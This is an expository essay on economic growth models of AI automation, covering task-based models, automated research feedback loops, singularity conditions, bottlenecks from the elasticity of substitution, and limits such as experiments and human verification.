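In *The Race Between Machine and Man*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2016) let the model's list of tasks change. People keep inventing more complex tasks, which replace the oldest ones, and at first people are better than machines at the new tasks. For example, an economy might have ten tasks, of which machines do four. Every decade, machines take over one more task, one of the old automated tasks becomes obsolete, and a new task appears that only people can do. After a century, machines have taken over ten tasks that people used to do,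 but they still do four out of ten, and the capital share hasn't changed. The economy grows at a steady rate because people are more productive at each new task than at the ones before.

There is good evidence that new work has been important. In 2000, about 70% of US software developers had job titles that were new at the time. US employment grew by 17.5% from 1980 to 2007, and Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute about half of that to faster growth in occupations with new job titles. The economist Wassily Leontief had compared workers to the horses that engines made redundant. Acemoglu and Restrepo use this evidence to reply that people, unlike horses, can move on to new and more complex tasks.

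Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that automation and the invention of new tasks have kept pace for so long because each regulates the other. A wave of automation makes labour cheaper relative to machines, which reduces the gain from automating the next task and increases the gain from inventing tasks for people. This can keep growth stable, but if capital is cheap enough compared with wages in the long run, inventing tasks for people stops being worthwhile and machines end up doing everything. Output is then proportional to capital, as in Y = AK.

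The explanation also depends on people being better than machines at new tasks when those tasks first appear. People had this advantage over looms and spreadsheets, which couldn't do anything outside their original purpose, but wouldn't have it over an AI that could learn new jobs as well as people do. Trammell and Korinek add that people have a limited set of mental and physical abilities, so machines that matched all of them could do any task a person could.

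Aghion and colleagues kept the list of tasks fixed and instead assumed that tasks are poor substitutes for one another. Under this assumption, when machines make something cheap, people spend a smaller share of their income on it, as they have done with food. Automation gives capital more tasks, but each automated task accounts for a smaller share of income, so capital's total share can stay stable. In one of their simulations, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year. The share of tasks that are automated approaches 100%, while capital's share of income settles at about one third and growth at about 2%.

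Automation still matters to growth in a model like this. Jones and Tonetti, who also assume that tasks are poor substitutes for one another, estimate that US productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would have been 87% lower if machines had kept improving but had never taken over any new tasks. (The figure falls to 57% if tasks are even worse substitutes than they assume.) On this account, continued automation kept growth at 2% when it would otherwise have slowed.

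Both changes make the model consistent with the historical record. Output still becomes proportional to capital once machines do every task, in Aghion and colleagues' model as in Acemoglu and Restrepo's. No economy has ever automated every task, so 150 years of steady growth can't show what would happen if one did. The record is evidence against Zeira's formula for economies that are only partly automated. If machines do 29 tasks out of 30, the formula gives long-run growth of 30% a year, while growth in Aghion and colleagues' simulation stays close to 2% however few tasks are left for people.

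## What does automating research add?

Once machines do all the work, how soon growth reaches 30% depends heavily on how fast productivity, A, rises. People raise A largely through research, and most research is cognitive work, such as choosing a problem, designing an experiment and making sense of the result. AI that can do every cognitive task can therefore do nearly all of a scientist's job, leaving only physical work such as handling test tubes. This means that AI that meets the task-based definition can speed up growth in a second way, by improving technology rather than adding machines.

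### The idea production function

Economists describe research much as they describe a factory, with a formula that turns inputs into output. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives a common version of this "idea production function":

gA = c × S^λ × A^(−β)

Here gA is the growth rate of technology, S is the number of researchers, and c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help at any one time. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how much harder it becomes to find new ideas as technology advances. If β is 3, the same researchers make progress half as fast once technology is 26% better.

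For growth to stay constant, the gain from extra researchers has to cancel the growing difficulty of finding ideas. That happens when λ × gS = β × gA, where gS is the growth rate of the number of researchers, so in the long run

gA = (λ/β) × gS

Technology grows steadily only if the number of researchers also grows steadily. According to Trammell and Korinek, Nicholas Bloom and co-authors estimated in 2020 that λ/β is about one third for the whole economy. At that ratio, a research workforce that grows 3% a year produces technological growth of 1% a year. If the workforce then stopped growing, technological growth would fall to 0.5% a year within about 33 years and keep falling, assuming λ is 1 and β is 3.

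This is roughly what has happened in rich countries for more than a century. The number of researchers has grown enormously, while technology has advanced at about the same rate. Only so many of a country's people can become researchers, so eventually the number of researchers can't grow faster than the population.

### Buying researchers instead of raising them

If machines take over research gradually, a fixed number of scientists can have the same effect as a growing number. Aghion and colleagues show this for the case where machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining research tasks each year. The scientists concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, so the number working on each task keeps growing.

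When machines do all the research, S in the formula becomes the number of machine researchers, which a society can buy with its output. Suppose people are still essential for producing goods, so that output rises in proportion to technology. A 1% improvement in technology then raises output by 1%, which eventually pays for 1% more machine researchers, which raise the pace of research by λ%. But the improvement also makes the next idea β% harder to find. Growth keeps speeding up only if λ is greater than β.

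Trammell and Korinek conclude that if λ/β is one third, automating research alone wouldn't sustain even steady growth with a constant population. If the population grew 1% a year, automating research would raise long-run technological growth from 0.33% to 0.5% a year.

The result changes if machines also do part of the production. In Zeira's model, when machines do a share a of production tasks, a 1% improvement in technology eventually raises output by 1/(1 − a)%. The condition for growth to keep speeding up becomes

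λ/(1 − a) > β

| Estimate of λ/β | Share of production tasks machines must do |
|---|---|
| 1/3 (Bloom and co-authors) | More than 67% |
| 3/5 (Ekerdt and Wu) | More than 40% |
| Above 1 | None |

Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu get their higher estimate by accounting for the fall in average ability as more people became researchers. That wouldn't happen with AI, because a company can run as many copies of its best model as it likes. Capital already earns about 42% of income in US private business, so if their estimate is right and Zeira's formula holds, automating research might be enough without any further automation of production. If machines did all the production, a would be 1, and growth would keep speeding up however fast ideas became harder to find.

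Even where the condition fails, automating research could cause a large temporary surge. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if AI used computing power as efficiently as the brain, the Nvidia chips that existed in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The stock of chips has been doubling about every ten months, and at that rate it would grow a hundredfold in five and a half years.

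Suppose research effort rose a hundredfold overnight and then stayed constant. With λ/β at one third, technology would eventually be 4.6 times as advanced as it would otherwise have been (the cube root of 100). How soon depends on λ and β separately:

| λ | β | Technology after 10 years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3.1 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| No surge in research | | 1.1 |

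In the top row, technology advances as far in ten years as it would in over a century at 1% a year. In the third row, most people might not notice much difference. Bloom and co-authors could estimate only the ratio, so we can't use their figure to determine which row is closest to the truth.

Trammell and Korinek themselves give the best reply to the claim that automating research isn't enough, which is that the automated researchers could invent robots able to do the production as well. If they did so before the surge in growth ended, an acceleration that would otherwise have faded could become permanent.

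### The two singularities

Aghion and colleagues contrast the Type I explosion, in which the growth rate rises forever but stays finite, with a Type II explosion, in which output becomes infinite on a particular date. Writers use "technological singularity" for both. Vernor Vinge seems to have meant Type II, while Ray Kurzweil, who expects a singularity around 2045, seems to mean Type I.

Machine researchers bought out of output can produce a Type II explosion. Let m be the margin by which the condition above holds, λ/(1 − a) − β. If the stock of machines keeps pace with output, technology grows at the rate g₀ × A^m, where g₀ is its growth rate at the start and A starts at 1. The solution is

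A(t) = (1 − m × g₀ × t)^(−1/m)

which becomes infinite after 1/(m × g₀) years. With m equal to 1 and growth starting at 1% a year, that is 100 years. The first doubling of technology takes 50 years, the second 25, the third 12.5, and so on. Infinitely many doublings fit into a century because each takes half as long as the one before. With m equal to 0.1, the same economy would take 1,000 years.

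Machines don't have to do every task for this to happen. Aghion and colleagues found that if the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 1, automating enough of production and research will do. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, reach the same result in a similar model, because a fast-growing stock of machines sets off an explosion in research that feeds on itself. (One step in Aghion and colleagues' published proof was wrong. Philip Trammell noticed and supplied a correct proof, so the result stands. Jones has since added a note linking to what he calls an elegant proof by ChatGPT.)

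No economy can produce an infinite amount of anything, so some limit missing from the model must take effect before the date of a Type II explosion, and that date is not a forecast. Natural resources might run short, experiments might take too long, or there might be only so much technology to discover, in which case β would eventually rise without limit. In the 100-year example, technological growth passes 30% a year only about three years before the explosion. If the missing limit took effect at 10%, growth would never reach 30%.

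Growth of this kind has happened before. Trammell and Korinek point out that the same equations, with people in place of machines, describe most of human history. More food allowed more people, more people had more ideas, and better ideas produced more food. The economist Michael Kremer used such a model in 1993 to explain a million years of accelerating population growth. The acceleration ended when people in richer countries began to have fewer children and population stopped rising in step with output. Machines might avoid that particular limit, since a company that can afford more of them will usually buy more.

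### A network of research sectors

One third is an average for the whole economy, and estimates for the industries that build AI are much higher. The efficiency of computer chips has grown about five times as fast as the workforce that improves them, which suggests a λ/β of about 5 if the chip industry got no help from discoveries elsewhere. For AI software, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, report central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. An "intelligence explosion" is an acceleration in which AI improves AI, compressing years of progress into months or less. They calculate that if the returns stayed at these levels and nothing else slowed AI progress, it would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation.

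*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) puts these industries into one model of the economy, in which progress in one research sector makes research in the others more productive. The paper uses "explosive" to mean growth whose rate keeps rising, not growth above 30% a year.

Two kinds of feedback drive the model. The technological loop runs between the research sectors. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, who can design better chips, which run still more researchers. In the economic loop, AI raises output, and people spend some of the extra output on more computing power, which does more research and more ordinary work. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

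In Davidson, Halperin and colleagues' summary, *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, the condition depends on labour's share of income today, how quickly returns diminish in each technology sector, and the share of tasks AI has taken over in each sector. If AI took over the same share everywhere, 13% would be enough to meet it.

A simplified condition, which isn't the one in their paper but has the same ingredients, shows how the threshold can be so low. The amount of work AI can do depends on how many chips people buy, how good the chips are and how efficient the software is. Suppose that it rises by 1%. If AI does a share f of the tasks in every sector, the extra work improves chips by 5f%, software by 1.2f% and general technology by f/3%, using the estimates of λ/β above. The improvement in general technology raises output by 0.5f%, because of the extra investment it allows, and the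 additional AI workers in production raise output by another f%. Better chips, better software and higher output each increase the amount of work AI can do, so the effects add up:

| Where AI does the tasks | Contribution to the loop |
|---|---|
| Producing goods and services | f × 1 |
| Research into general technology | f × 0.5 |
| Research into chips | f × 5 |
| Research into AI software | f × 1.2 |
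| Total | f × 7.7 |

If the total is more than 1, each increase in AI's work leads to a larger increase, and growth accelerates. For the total to exceed 1, f must be above 1/7.7, or about 13%.

Most of the total comes from chips. If the returns to chip research were 1 instead of 5, the threshold would be 27%. The returns could well fall below 5, since the estimate comes from decades in which engineers kept shrinking transistors, which they can't do indefinitely. Davidson and colleagues write in the summary that automating a task in hardware research contributes about ten times as much to explosive growth as automating one in the production of final goods. In the simplified condition, the ratio is five to one for production and ten to one for research into general technology.

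Growth would speed up well before the threshold. In the model, automating 8% of tasks doubles the long-run growth rate, and automating 13% makes growth accelerate indefinitely. The effect is so uneven because each additional automated task strengthens all the feedback loops at once.

Passing the threshold wouldn't necessarily change much in a lifetime. Davidson and colleagues warn that if the loops are only just strong enough, output might take many decades to become infinite. But in their simulation based on recent trends in AI, a singularity arrives within six years if AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors. In the simplified condition, software contributes 1.2 and the other sectors about 0.3, for a total of 1.5, well past the threshold. If the returns to software research were only 0.8, software alone would fall short of the threshold, but automating 5% of tasks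 elsewhere would be enough to pass it.

### When AI can't make up for the missing people

The 13% figure depends on the same assumption as Zeira's formula, that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 1. Under that assumption, additional work by AI can always make up, at least partly, for a shortage of the work that only people can do. Past automation didn't speed up growth, which is a good reason to doubt that 13% would be enough.

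Davidson and colleagues think bottlenecks are important to the economics of AI. If tasks are poor substitutes for one another, each addition to a large stock of AI workers raises output by less than the last, and the acceleration fades. But they find that growth can still be explosive if AI takes over new tasks fast enough, because the bottleneck keeps shrinking. The effect on growth therefore depends on how quickly AI takes over tasks, not just on the percentage it can perform at a given time.

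*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of AI progress. Efficiency improvements let the same chips run more AI researchers, so they act like population growth. Capability improvements let AI do research tasks that only people could do before, but they don't add researchers. A laboratory with a billion AI researchers, none of which can choose a good research question, needs capability improvements. If capability improves too slowly, the few tasks left for people determine the pace of research, and its growth rate either stays below a ceiling or falls towards zero.

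### How many researchers can work at once?

In the idea production function, enough researchers can make technology advance at any speed. If λ is 0.5, a million times as many researchers make progress a thousand times as fast. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that the speed must have a limit. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. They would have to find an improvement, install it, test it and then build on the result, and these steps have to happen in order no matter how many people work on them.

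Trammell therefore adds a limit on how much research effort people or machines can usefully apply at one time. Better tools raise the limit, as when an accurate simulator of a factory lets engineers test many changes at once. If the limit rises at least as fast as the number of AI researchers, the usual results hold. If it rises more slowly but still faster than technology in general, growth still explodes, but later. If it rises just fast enough to allow steady growth, automating research may make growth faster without making it accelerate indefinitely.

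One reply is that AI researchers should be much easier to coordinate than people. A new copy doesn't need years of education, and it can read every other copy's code and experimental records. Trammell expects this to allow a large but finite increase in how many researchers can work together. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that the benefit might shrink, because a fast-growing AI workforce would probably start with the work that is easiest to divide up, leaving each additional researcher with less to contribute.

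Another reply is that AI researchers could become better as well as more numerous. They might get better at choosing which experiments to run. Developers could also make them think more differently from one another than today's copies do. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than Einstein and Bohr did. These gains would still be available even if the number of researchers were limited.

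Hardly anyone has tried to measure the limit. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem and a fixed amount of time, to see when adding agents stops helping. Until someone does this, forecasts such as a singularity within six years leave out a number that could change them a great deal. The objection is much weaker against the claim that automation would make research considerably faster than it is now.

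### Experiments need chips and time

Automated researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Suppose a company's chips can run a thousand experiments a month. A million brilliant automated researchers would choose better experiments than a hundred people, but they would still have only a thousand results a month to learn from.

For an intelligence explosion driven by software alone, with no new chips, the crucial question is how large the experiments have to be. Chan and colleagues report that, on the limited data available, such an explosion isn't possible if experiments need proportionally more computing power as the largest models grow. Better software would then make AI researchers more plentiful without letting them run more of the experiments that matter. If researchers can learn what they need from small models, the constraint is much looser. They can already make some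 predictions from very small experiments, but such experiments may reveal little about what works in the largest models. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence mixed and want companies to report how they divide their spending between people, experiments and AI researchers. (Davidson and Korinek are authors of this paper as well as of the network model, so the two aren't independent assessments.)

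Training time is a separate constraint. The training run for a new model can take three months or more, and buying more chips doesn't necessarily shorten it, because some calculations depend on the results of others. Developers can partly avoid the delay by repeatedly improving an existing model after its main training, but nobody knows how much they can improve a model this way.

The loops in Davidson and colleagues' model let the economy make more chips, but chip factories take years to build. Research may also need information that only the wider economy can provide. Trammell and Korinek suggest that even a huge number of virtual Einsteins might run short of data about how people do their work. If that data grows only in proportion to output, then output, not the number of AI researchers, sets the pace of research. The more demanding condition given earlier, with λ/β at one third, could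 then be more accurate than the condition for software alone.

### Who would pay for the research?

A company pays for research partly because it expects to profit from an invention until somebody produces a better one. The sooner that happens, the less the company earns. In an appendix, Aghion and colleagues model inventions that take two steps, one that machines can do and one that needs people. Speeding up the machine step brings the next invention sooner, which reduces the reward for the human step. In the extreme case, people stop doing the human step and growth gradually falls to zero.

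This is a problem for research that depends on patents or a head start, but governments already fund a lot of research without expecting a profit, and they could fund more. The argument is also weaker when AI does both steps cheaply, because even a short period of profit might then cover the cost.

### Whether the loop already sustains itself

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) states the condition for a self-sustaining acceleration in a form that a company could check. Anthropic would have met it if replacing its model Claude Opus 4.7 with Opus 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive. That is harder than making researchers 15% faster at their own tasks, because human labour is only one of the inputs to AI research. A rough calculation from the previous two years of progress puts the gain below 15%. Chan and colleagues also judge that AI hasn't reached the threshold,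 though they think newer systems are probably approaching it. The gain from each new model has been growing. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, neither of which could do any research.

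## Why does it matter that AI can do every task and not just most?

Zeira's formula and the 13% threshold for explosive growth both depend on an elasticity of substitution of 1 between tasks. If the elasticity is below 1, AI that does 95% of tasks may have a very different effect from AI that does all of them.

### Baumol's cost disease

The economist William Baumol described the underlying problem in 1967. Suppose an economy has 100 workers, and people always want loaves and haircuts in equal numbers. At first a worker can make one loaf or give one haircut an hour, so 50 workers bake and 50 cut hair. Better ovens then let each baker make ten loaves an hour. Because people still want as many haircuts as loaves, most of the bakers become hairdressers, and the economy produces about 91 of each an hour. If bakers became a hundred times as productive as they were at first, it would produce 99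 of each, and even better ovens could never quite double the original output of 50.

Growth slows as the share of workers who bake falls. If bakers become 10% more productive every year, the economy grows by 5% a year when half the workers bake, but by 0.9% when one in eleven does. Haircuts also become more expensive compared with bread, because a haircut takes as long as ever while everyone's wages rise. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

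Farming and manufacturing have followed this pattern. Aghion and colleagues summarize it by saying that growth is limited by whatever is "essential and yet hard to improve". In their version of the task model, where the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1, the tasks people still do limit growth.

### How much AI can add while people still do some tasks

Davidson gives a formula for the most that AI could add to output when it does only some of the tasks. In its simplest form, the economy has many equally important tasks, and only people and AI do any work. Output is

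Y = [average of yᵢ^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where yᵢ is the quantity of task i. The number ρ is another way of writing the elasticity of substitution, since σ = 1/(1 − ρ). A negative ρ means that σ is below 1.

At first, people do one unit of every task, so output Y is 1. AI then takes over a share x of the tasks, and everyone moves to the remaining 1 − x. Each remaining task gets 1/(1 − x) times as much labour. If AI does as much of each of its tasks as people do of each of theirs, output also rises to 1/(1 − x), which is 2 when AI does half the tasks.

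Next, suppose that there is unlimited AI. An infinite quantity raised to a negative power is zero, so AI's tasks drop out of the average, leaving

Y = [(1 − x) × (1/(1 − x))^ρ]^(1/ρ) = 1/(1 − x)^(1 − 1/ρ)

This is the ceiling on output. Davidson's best guess is that ρ is −0.5, which makes the exponent 3, but he considers the evidence for it only weakly relevant. The table also shows the ceiling for two lower values of ρ.

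| Share of tasks AI does | ρ = −0.5 (σ = 0.67) | ρ = −2 (σ = 0.33) | ρ = −4 (σ = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 times | 1.4 times | 1.3 times |
| 50% | 8 times | 2.8 times | 2.4 times |
| 75% | 64 times | 8 times | 5.7 times |
| 90% | 1,000 times | 32 times | 18 times |
| 99% | 1,000,000 times | 1,000 times | 316 times |
| 100% | No ceiling | No ceiling | No ceiling |

If AI can do 90% of tasks, a fairly small change in the elasticity, from 0.67 to 0.33, lowers the ceiling from a thousandfold increase to a 32-fold one. If AI can do every task, the elasticity makes no difference, because no human task is left to hold back the others.

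An economy with a limited amount of AI stays below the ceiling. Suppose that AI can do 90% of the tasks, and that one AI worker does as much as one person. The same production function then gives these levels of output:

| AI workers per person | 90% of tasks, ρ = −0.5 | 90% of tasks, ρ = −2 | Every task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 | 73 | 31 | 101 |
| 10,000 | 620 | 32 | 10,001 |

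With nine AI workers per person, the 10% of tasks that only people can do don't limit output, because people make up a tenth of the combined workforce, which is just enough to do them. Korinek and Suh describe this kind of threshold in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*. If AI can do a large enough share of tasks for the amount of capital available, human labour stops being scarce even though AI still can't do some of the work. Wages then fall to what a machine doing the same work would earn, and output rises in proportion to the total number of workers, human and machine.

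For a while, AI that can do most tasks may have the same effect as AI that can do every task. Suppose AI can do 99% of tasks, and the number of AI workers starts at one per person and doubles every year. The remaining 1% would start to matter only after more than six years, when AI workers outnumbered people by 99 to 1.

### From a higher level to faster growth

When AI can do less than 100% of tasks, the ceiling limits the level of output, not its growth rate. If AI took over 90% of tasks and never learned another, output would rise towards the ceiling, and growth would then fall back to the pace at which people got better at the other 10%.

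But a one-off increase could take decades and look like explosive growth the whole time, so people living through it would have little reason to care that it was a one-off. Over 30 years, a thousandfold increase is growth of 26% a year, and a 32-fold increase is 12% a year.

Faster growth can also last if AI keeps taking over more tasks. If machines take over a constant fraction θ of the remaining tasks every year, as in the simulation by Aghion and colleagues, and are plentiful enough not to become the bottleneck themselves, output grows at about

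g = θ/(1 − σ)

This formula fits the US record fairly well. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines have taken over about 1.7% of the remaining tasks in private business each year since 1950. With their elasticity of 0.3, the formula gives growth of 2.4% a year, close to the actual US rate.

To sustain 30% growth, machines would have to take over half of the remaining tasks every eight years with Davidson's elasticity of 0.67, or every four years with an elasticity of 0.33. At the historical rate, automating half of the remaining tasks takes about 40 years. The faster pace would also have to continue as the tasks got harder. Halving the share of tasks that remain every four years would reduce it from 10% to 0.3% in two decades.

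### Weak links

In *AI and Our Economic Future*, Jones calls tasks that hold back everything else "weak links". The standard example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 because cold weather had made some rubber seals brittle. Making the engines twice as good wouldn't have saved it. Jones argues that growth won't accelerate much until machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

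Jones and Tonetti calculate what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at one group of tasks and nothing else changed. Output would be multiplied by

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

where s is the share of GDP that now pays for those tasks. Software is about 2% of GDP. With an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited free software would therefore raise GDP by about 2%, and with 0.3 by less than 1%.

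The software example can mislead because it covers only the tasks software already does. If software cost nothing and could do anything a programmer could describe, firms would use it for work they now pay people to do, and s would be much larger than 2%.

Jones and Tonetti also apply the formula to cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP. If machines were infinitely productive at this work, output would rise by just under a fifth. The published version of Jones's essay has a similar result. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), by the journal's managing editor, GDP would rise by 19% if AI replaced all cognitive labour and this labour made up half of the economy's inputs. The formula gives the same figure if the elasticity is 0.2.

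These figures are far below Davidson's, partly because the elasticity is lower and partly because the people whose work AI takes over don't move to other work. To separate the two effects, suppose that cognitive labour, other labour and capital each receive a third of GDP, and that AI does an unlimited amount of the cognitive work.

| | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|
| Displaced workers stay idle | 1.19 times | 2.25 times |
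| Displaced workers do the remaining work equally well | 1.48 times | 3.1 times |

The elasticity matters more, but ignoring what displaced workers do next is still a serious omission. With an elasticity of 0.3, the gain is 48% if they all find other work and 19% if none do. The actual gain is probably in between, since many workers would do poorly in a new occupation for at least a few years, as an accountant might as an electrician.

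For the longer run, Jones and Tonetti simulate an economy in which automation produces new ideas and new ideas lead to more automation. They consider two rates of machine improvement. If AI continues the pattern of US private business since 1950, machines' productivity at their tasks grows 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's. If AI makes every industry like the computer industry, the difference in growth rates is 9.5 points.

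In the slower case, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be with steady growth. (In the January 2026 version, the figure for 2060 was 19%.) In the faster case, growth passes 6% by 2030 and is close to 10% by 2040. In newer simulations, which Jones presented in May as "Moore's Law Everywhere", growth reaches 13%.

Jones and Tonetti run each case with three assumptions about the last tasks. Machines might eventually do all of them, might never do the last 3%, or might leave people a share that shrinks towards zero without reaching it. In the slower case, the three paths look the same for the next 75 years. After that, growth explodes if machines can do everything, and falls towards 0.5% a year, the pace at which people improve, if they can't do the last 3%. In the faster case, the choice of assumption matters within a few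 decades, because income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

Whether AI can do every task or only most of them matters little for most of this century if AI is like earlier automation, but it could decide the outcome by mid-century if AI is like computers. Neither case represents AI that learns to do all cognitive tasks within a few years, as several forecasters now expect, since even the faster case is based on the computer industry's record from 1987 to 2017.

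### How hard are the last tasks?

Korinek and Suh model the last tasks directly. They divide work into very small tasks and rank them by complexity, which they suggest measuring by how much computation a machine needs for each. Adding up a column of numbers takes almost no computation, while walking over rough ground takes a lot. In their model, machines can do every task below a certain complexity at any given time, and that limit rises exponentially as computers improve.

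The outcome then depends on how many very complex tasks there are. Suppose people still do 10% of tasks, and the complexity that machines can handle keeps doubling.

| Doublings | Many very complex tasks | Few very complex tasks | No tasks above a certain complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 5% | 1% | 0% |
| 2 | 2.5% | 0.01% | 0% |
| 3 | 1.25% | 0.000001% | 0% |

In the first column, machines take over half of the remaining tasks with each doubling. This corresponds to the "business-as-usual" scenario in Korinek and Suh's simulations, in which output and wages grow at about the pace of the past century. The last column corresponds to their two AGI scenarios, in which machines can do every task after 20 years in one and after five in the other. Growth is then about ten times as fast as in business as usual, while wages collapse.

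Another simulation covers a mixed case, in which AI quickly takes over a large block of cognitive jobs but a long tail of harder tasks remains. Wages collapse at first because there are too many people for the remaining work. Later, as machines become plentiful, human labour becomes scarce again and wages rise with output. The first few years alone might therefore give the false impression that people's work no longer mattered.

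The human brain can do only a finite amount of computation, which is a good argument that no task people do requires more than that. But computation may not be the only obstacle. A machine with more computing power than any brain might still run a particular hospital ward badly if nobody had ever recorded how the staff do it.

In *Data-Driven Automation*, Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) treat data as the obstacle to automating every task. In their model, machines get better at a task as data about it accumulates, and the data comes from doing the task. If the stock of machines is fixed, the share of tasks left for people falls according to a power law. For example, it might be 10% after 10 years, 5% after 20 and 2.5% after 40, so each halving takes twice as long as the one before.

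Machines could do these tasks, but people keep them because human labor is cheaper. An economy could therefore have AI that meets the task-based definition and still leave some work to people for a very long time. Farboodi and colleagues find that growth still explodes within a finite time despite this remaining human work, even when tasks are very poor substitutes, if the economy can keep building machines. Data improves the machines at tasks they already do, makes it worthwhile to use them for new ones, and doesn't wear out.

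### Tasks the economy could do without

In a production function with an elasticity below 1, every task is essential, meaning that output would fall to zero if any one task stopped being done. Jones and Tonetti suggest that people may keep doing some tasks for decades, such as running a kindergarten class, negotiating a delicate business deal and playing professional sport. Losing kindergartens would harm an economy, but factories, laboratories and power stations could keep expanding without professional footballers.

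Pascual Restrepo's *We Won't Be Missed* (2025) separates bottleneck work, which is essential to growth, from supplementary work, which is valuable but not essential. As computing power becomes more plentiful, the economy automates all the bottleneck work, while people may keep some of the supplementary work. From then on, output grows with the stock of computing power. Wages approach the cost of the computing power that could do the same work, and labour's share of income falls towards zero.

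Given Restrepo's distinction, faster growth requires AI to do only all the tasks that the rest of the economy depends on, rather than every task. The 100% threshold in the task-based definition is therefore stricter than necessary, though it is hard to say in advance by how much.

GDP statistics complicate this because they weight each product's growth by how much people spend on it. Suppose almost all manufactured goods became so cheap that people spent 90% of their income on live sport, theatre and human company. If the supply of these stayed fixed while everything else grew by 50% a year, real GDP would grow by only about 5% a year. Supplementary work wouldn't stop anyone from building factories, but it could keep measured growth well below 30%.

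### Checking the AI's work

Even if AI could do all other cognitive work, someone might still have to check it. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that growth will depend on "human verification bandwidth", meaning how much AI output people have time to check and take responsibility for. The cost of having AI do a task keeps falling as computing gets cheaper, but the cost of checking the result depends on human time. They think this explains why people first adopted AI for chat, pictures and short pieces of code, which a user can check in seconds.

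If checking a piece of work takes a tenth as long as doing it, people who only check can approve at most ten times as much work as they used to do. If they check one item in a hundred at random, they can approve a thousand times as much. So the limit on how much they can approve depends heavily on how many mistakes people are willing to miss, which might be quite a few in advertisements but very few in aircraft parts.

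The supply of good checkers could also shrink. People learn to judge work by doing a lot of it, and Catalini and colleagues expect firms to automate the junior jobs where they learn. Firms could use AI to check AI, but Catalini and colleagues warn that both systems may miss the same errors.

This last objection is reasonable for current systems but fits less well with the task-based definition. Checking a contract or an engineering drawing is a cognitive task that professionals do for pay, so AI that performs 100% of cognitive tasks must be able to check at least as well as they do. People might still not trust it to do so. A hospital, for example, might want a doctor's signature on a diagnosis, however accurate the AI is, because the doctor can be sued. People would then limit how much of the task got done, even though the AI could perform it.

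Firms may also skip the checking, and Catalini and colleagues expect competition to push them towards doing so. They warn of a "Hollow Economy", in which recorded output soars but much of it isn't what people wanted. The main effect of unchecked work might therefore be to make GDP a poor measure of how well off people are, rather than to slow its growth.

### Where the two sides disagree

Coey (2026) argues in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that the two sides expect such different amounts of growth largely because economists treat bottlenecks as serious constraints. The two sides disagree about how poorly tasks substitute for one another and how long the last tasks will remain unautomated.

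The available evidence on substitution favours the economists. Jones and Tonetti cite a survey of earlier estimates in which the elasticity between capital and labour averages 0.3, and two newer studies that estimate it at 0.4–0.5 and 0.5–0.7. They argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower still, since firms can also replace labour with capital by moving whole tasks from people to machines. Davidson's 0.67 is near the top of the highest range. But these estimates come from ordinary changes in wages and prices. Nobody has observed what firms do when one kind of work becomes a thousand times cheaper, and given enough time they might find ways to avoid needing the work that is still expensive.

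Computers are the closest thing to a test. A chip has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of US business income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. A fall is what we would expect if the elasticity is below 1. However, with an elasticity of 0.3 and no new uses, a tenfold rise in computing relative to output would have cut the share to less than a hundredth of what it was. The share fell by only about a third, which suggests that computers kept taking over new tasks. Optimists expect AI to do the same much faster.

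The evidence on how long the last tasks will take to automate is more mixed. Jones points out that self-driving cars are still spreading slowly more than 20 years after a 2005 desert race for them. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but there are now more radiologists, and they earn more, because they do more than read scans. These examples show that the last part of a job can take much longer to automate than the first. They are weaker evidence about AI that can learn many jobs at once, because engineers built the earlier systems for one job each.

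Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) makes this objection to Jones and Tonetti. Its author expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, because AI and robots will be better than people at every task that growth requires by about 2030. The elasticity stops mattering, on this view, once the weak links are no longer human labour. That is correct as far as human work is concerned, and it agrees with Jones and Tonetti's own simulations, in which growth explodes if machines can do everything. The objection is really to their dates. (Other inputs could still be scarce, and Bayesian Investor expects energy to be one of them.)

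A definition that requires AI to do 100% of cognitive tasks settles part of this dispute by assumption. If AI can do all of them, it no longer matters how well cognitive tasks substitute for one another. At 95%, it would matter a great deal, because the ceiling on output would be 8,000 times today's level with Davidson's elasticity and 42 times with an elasticity of 0.2.

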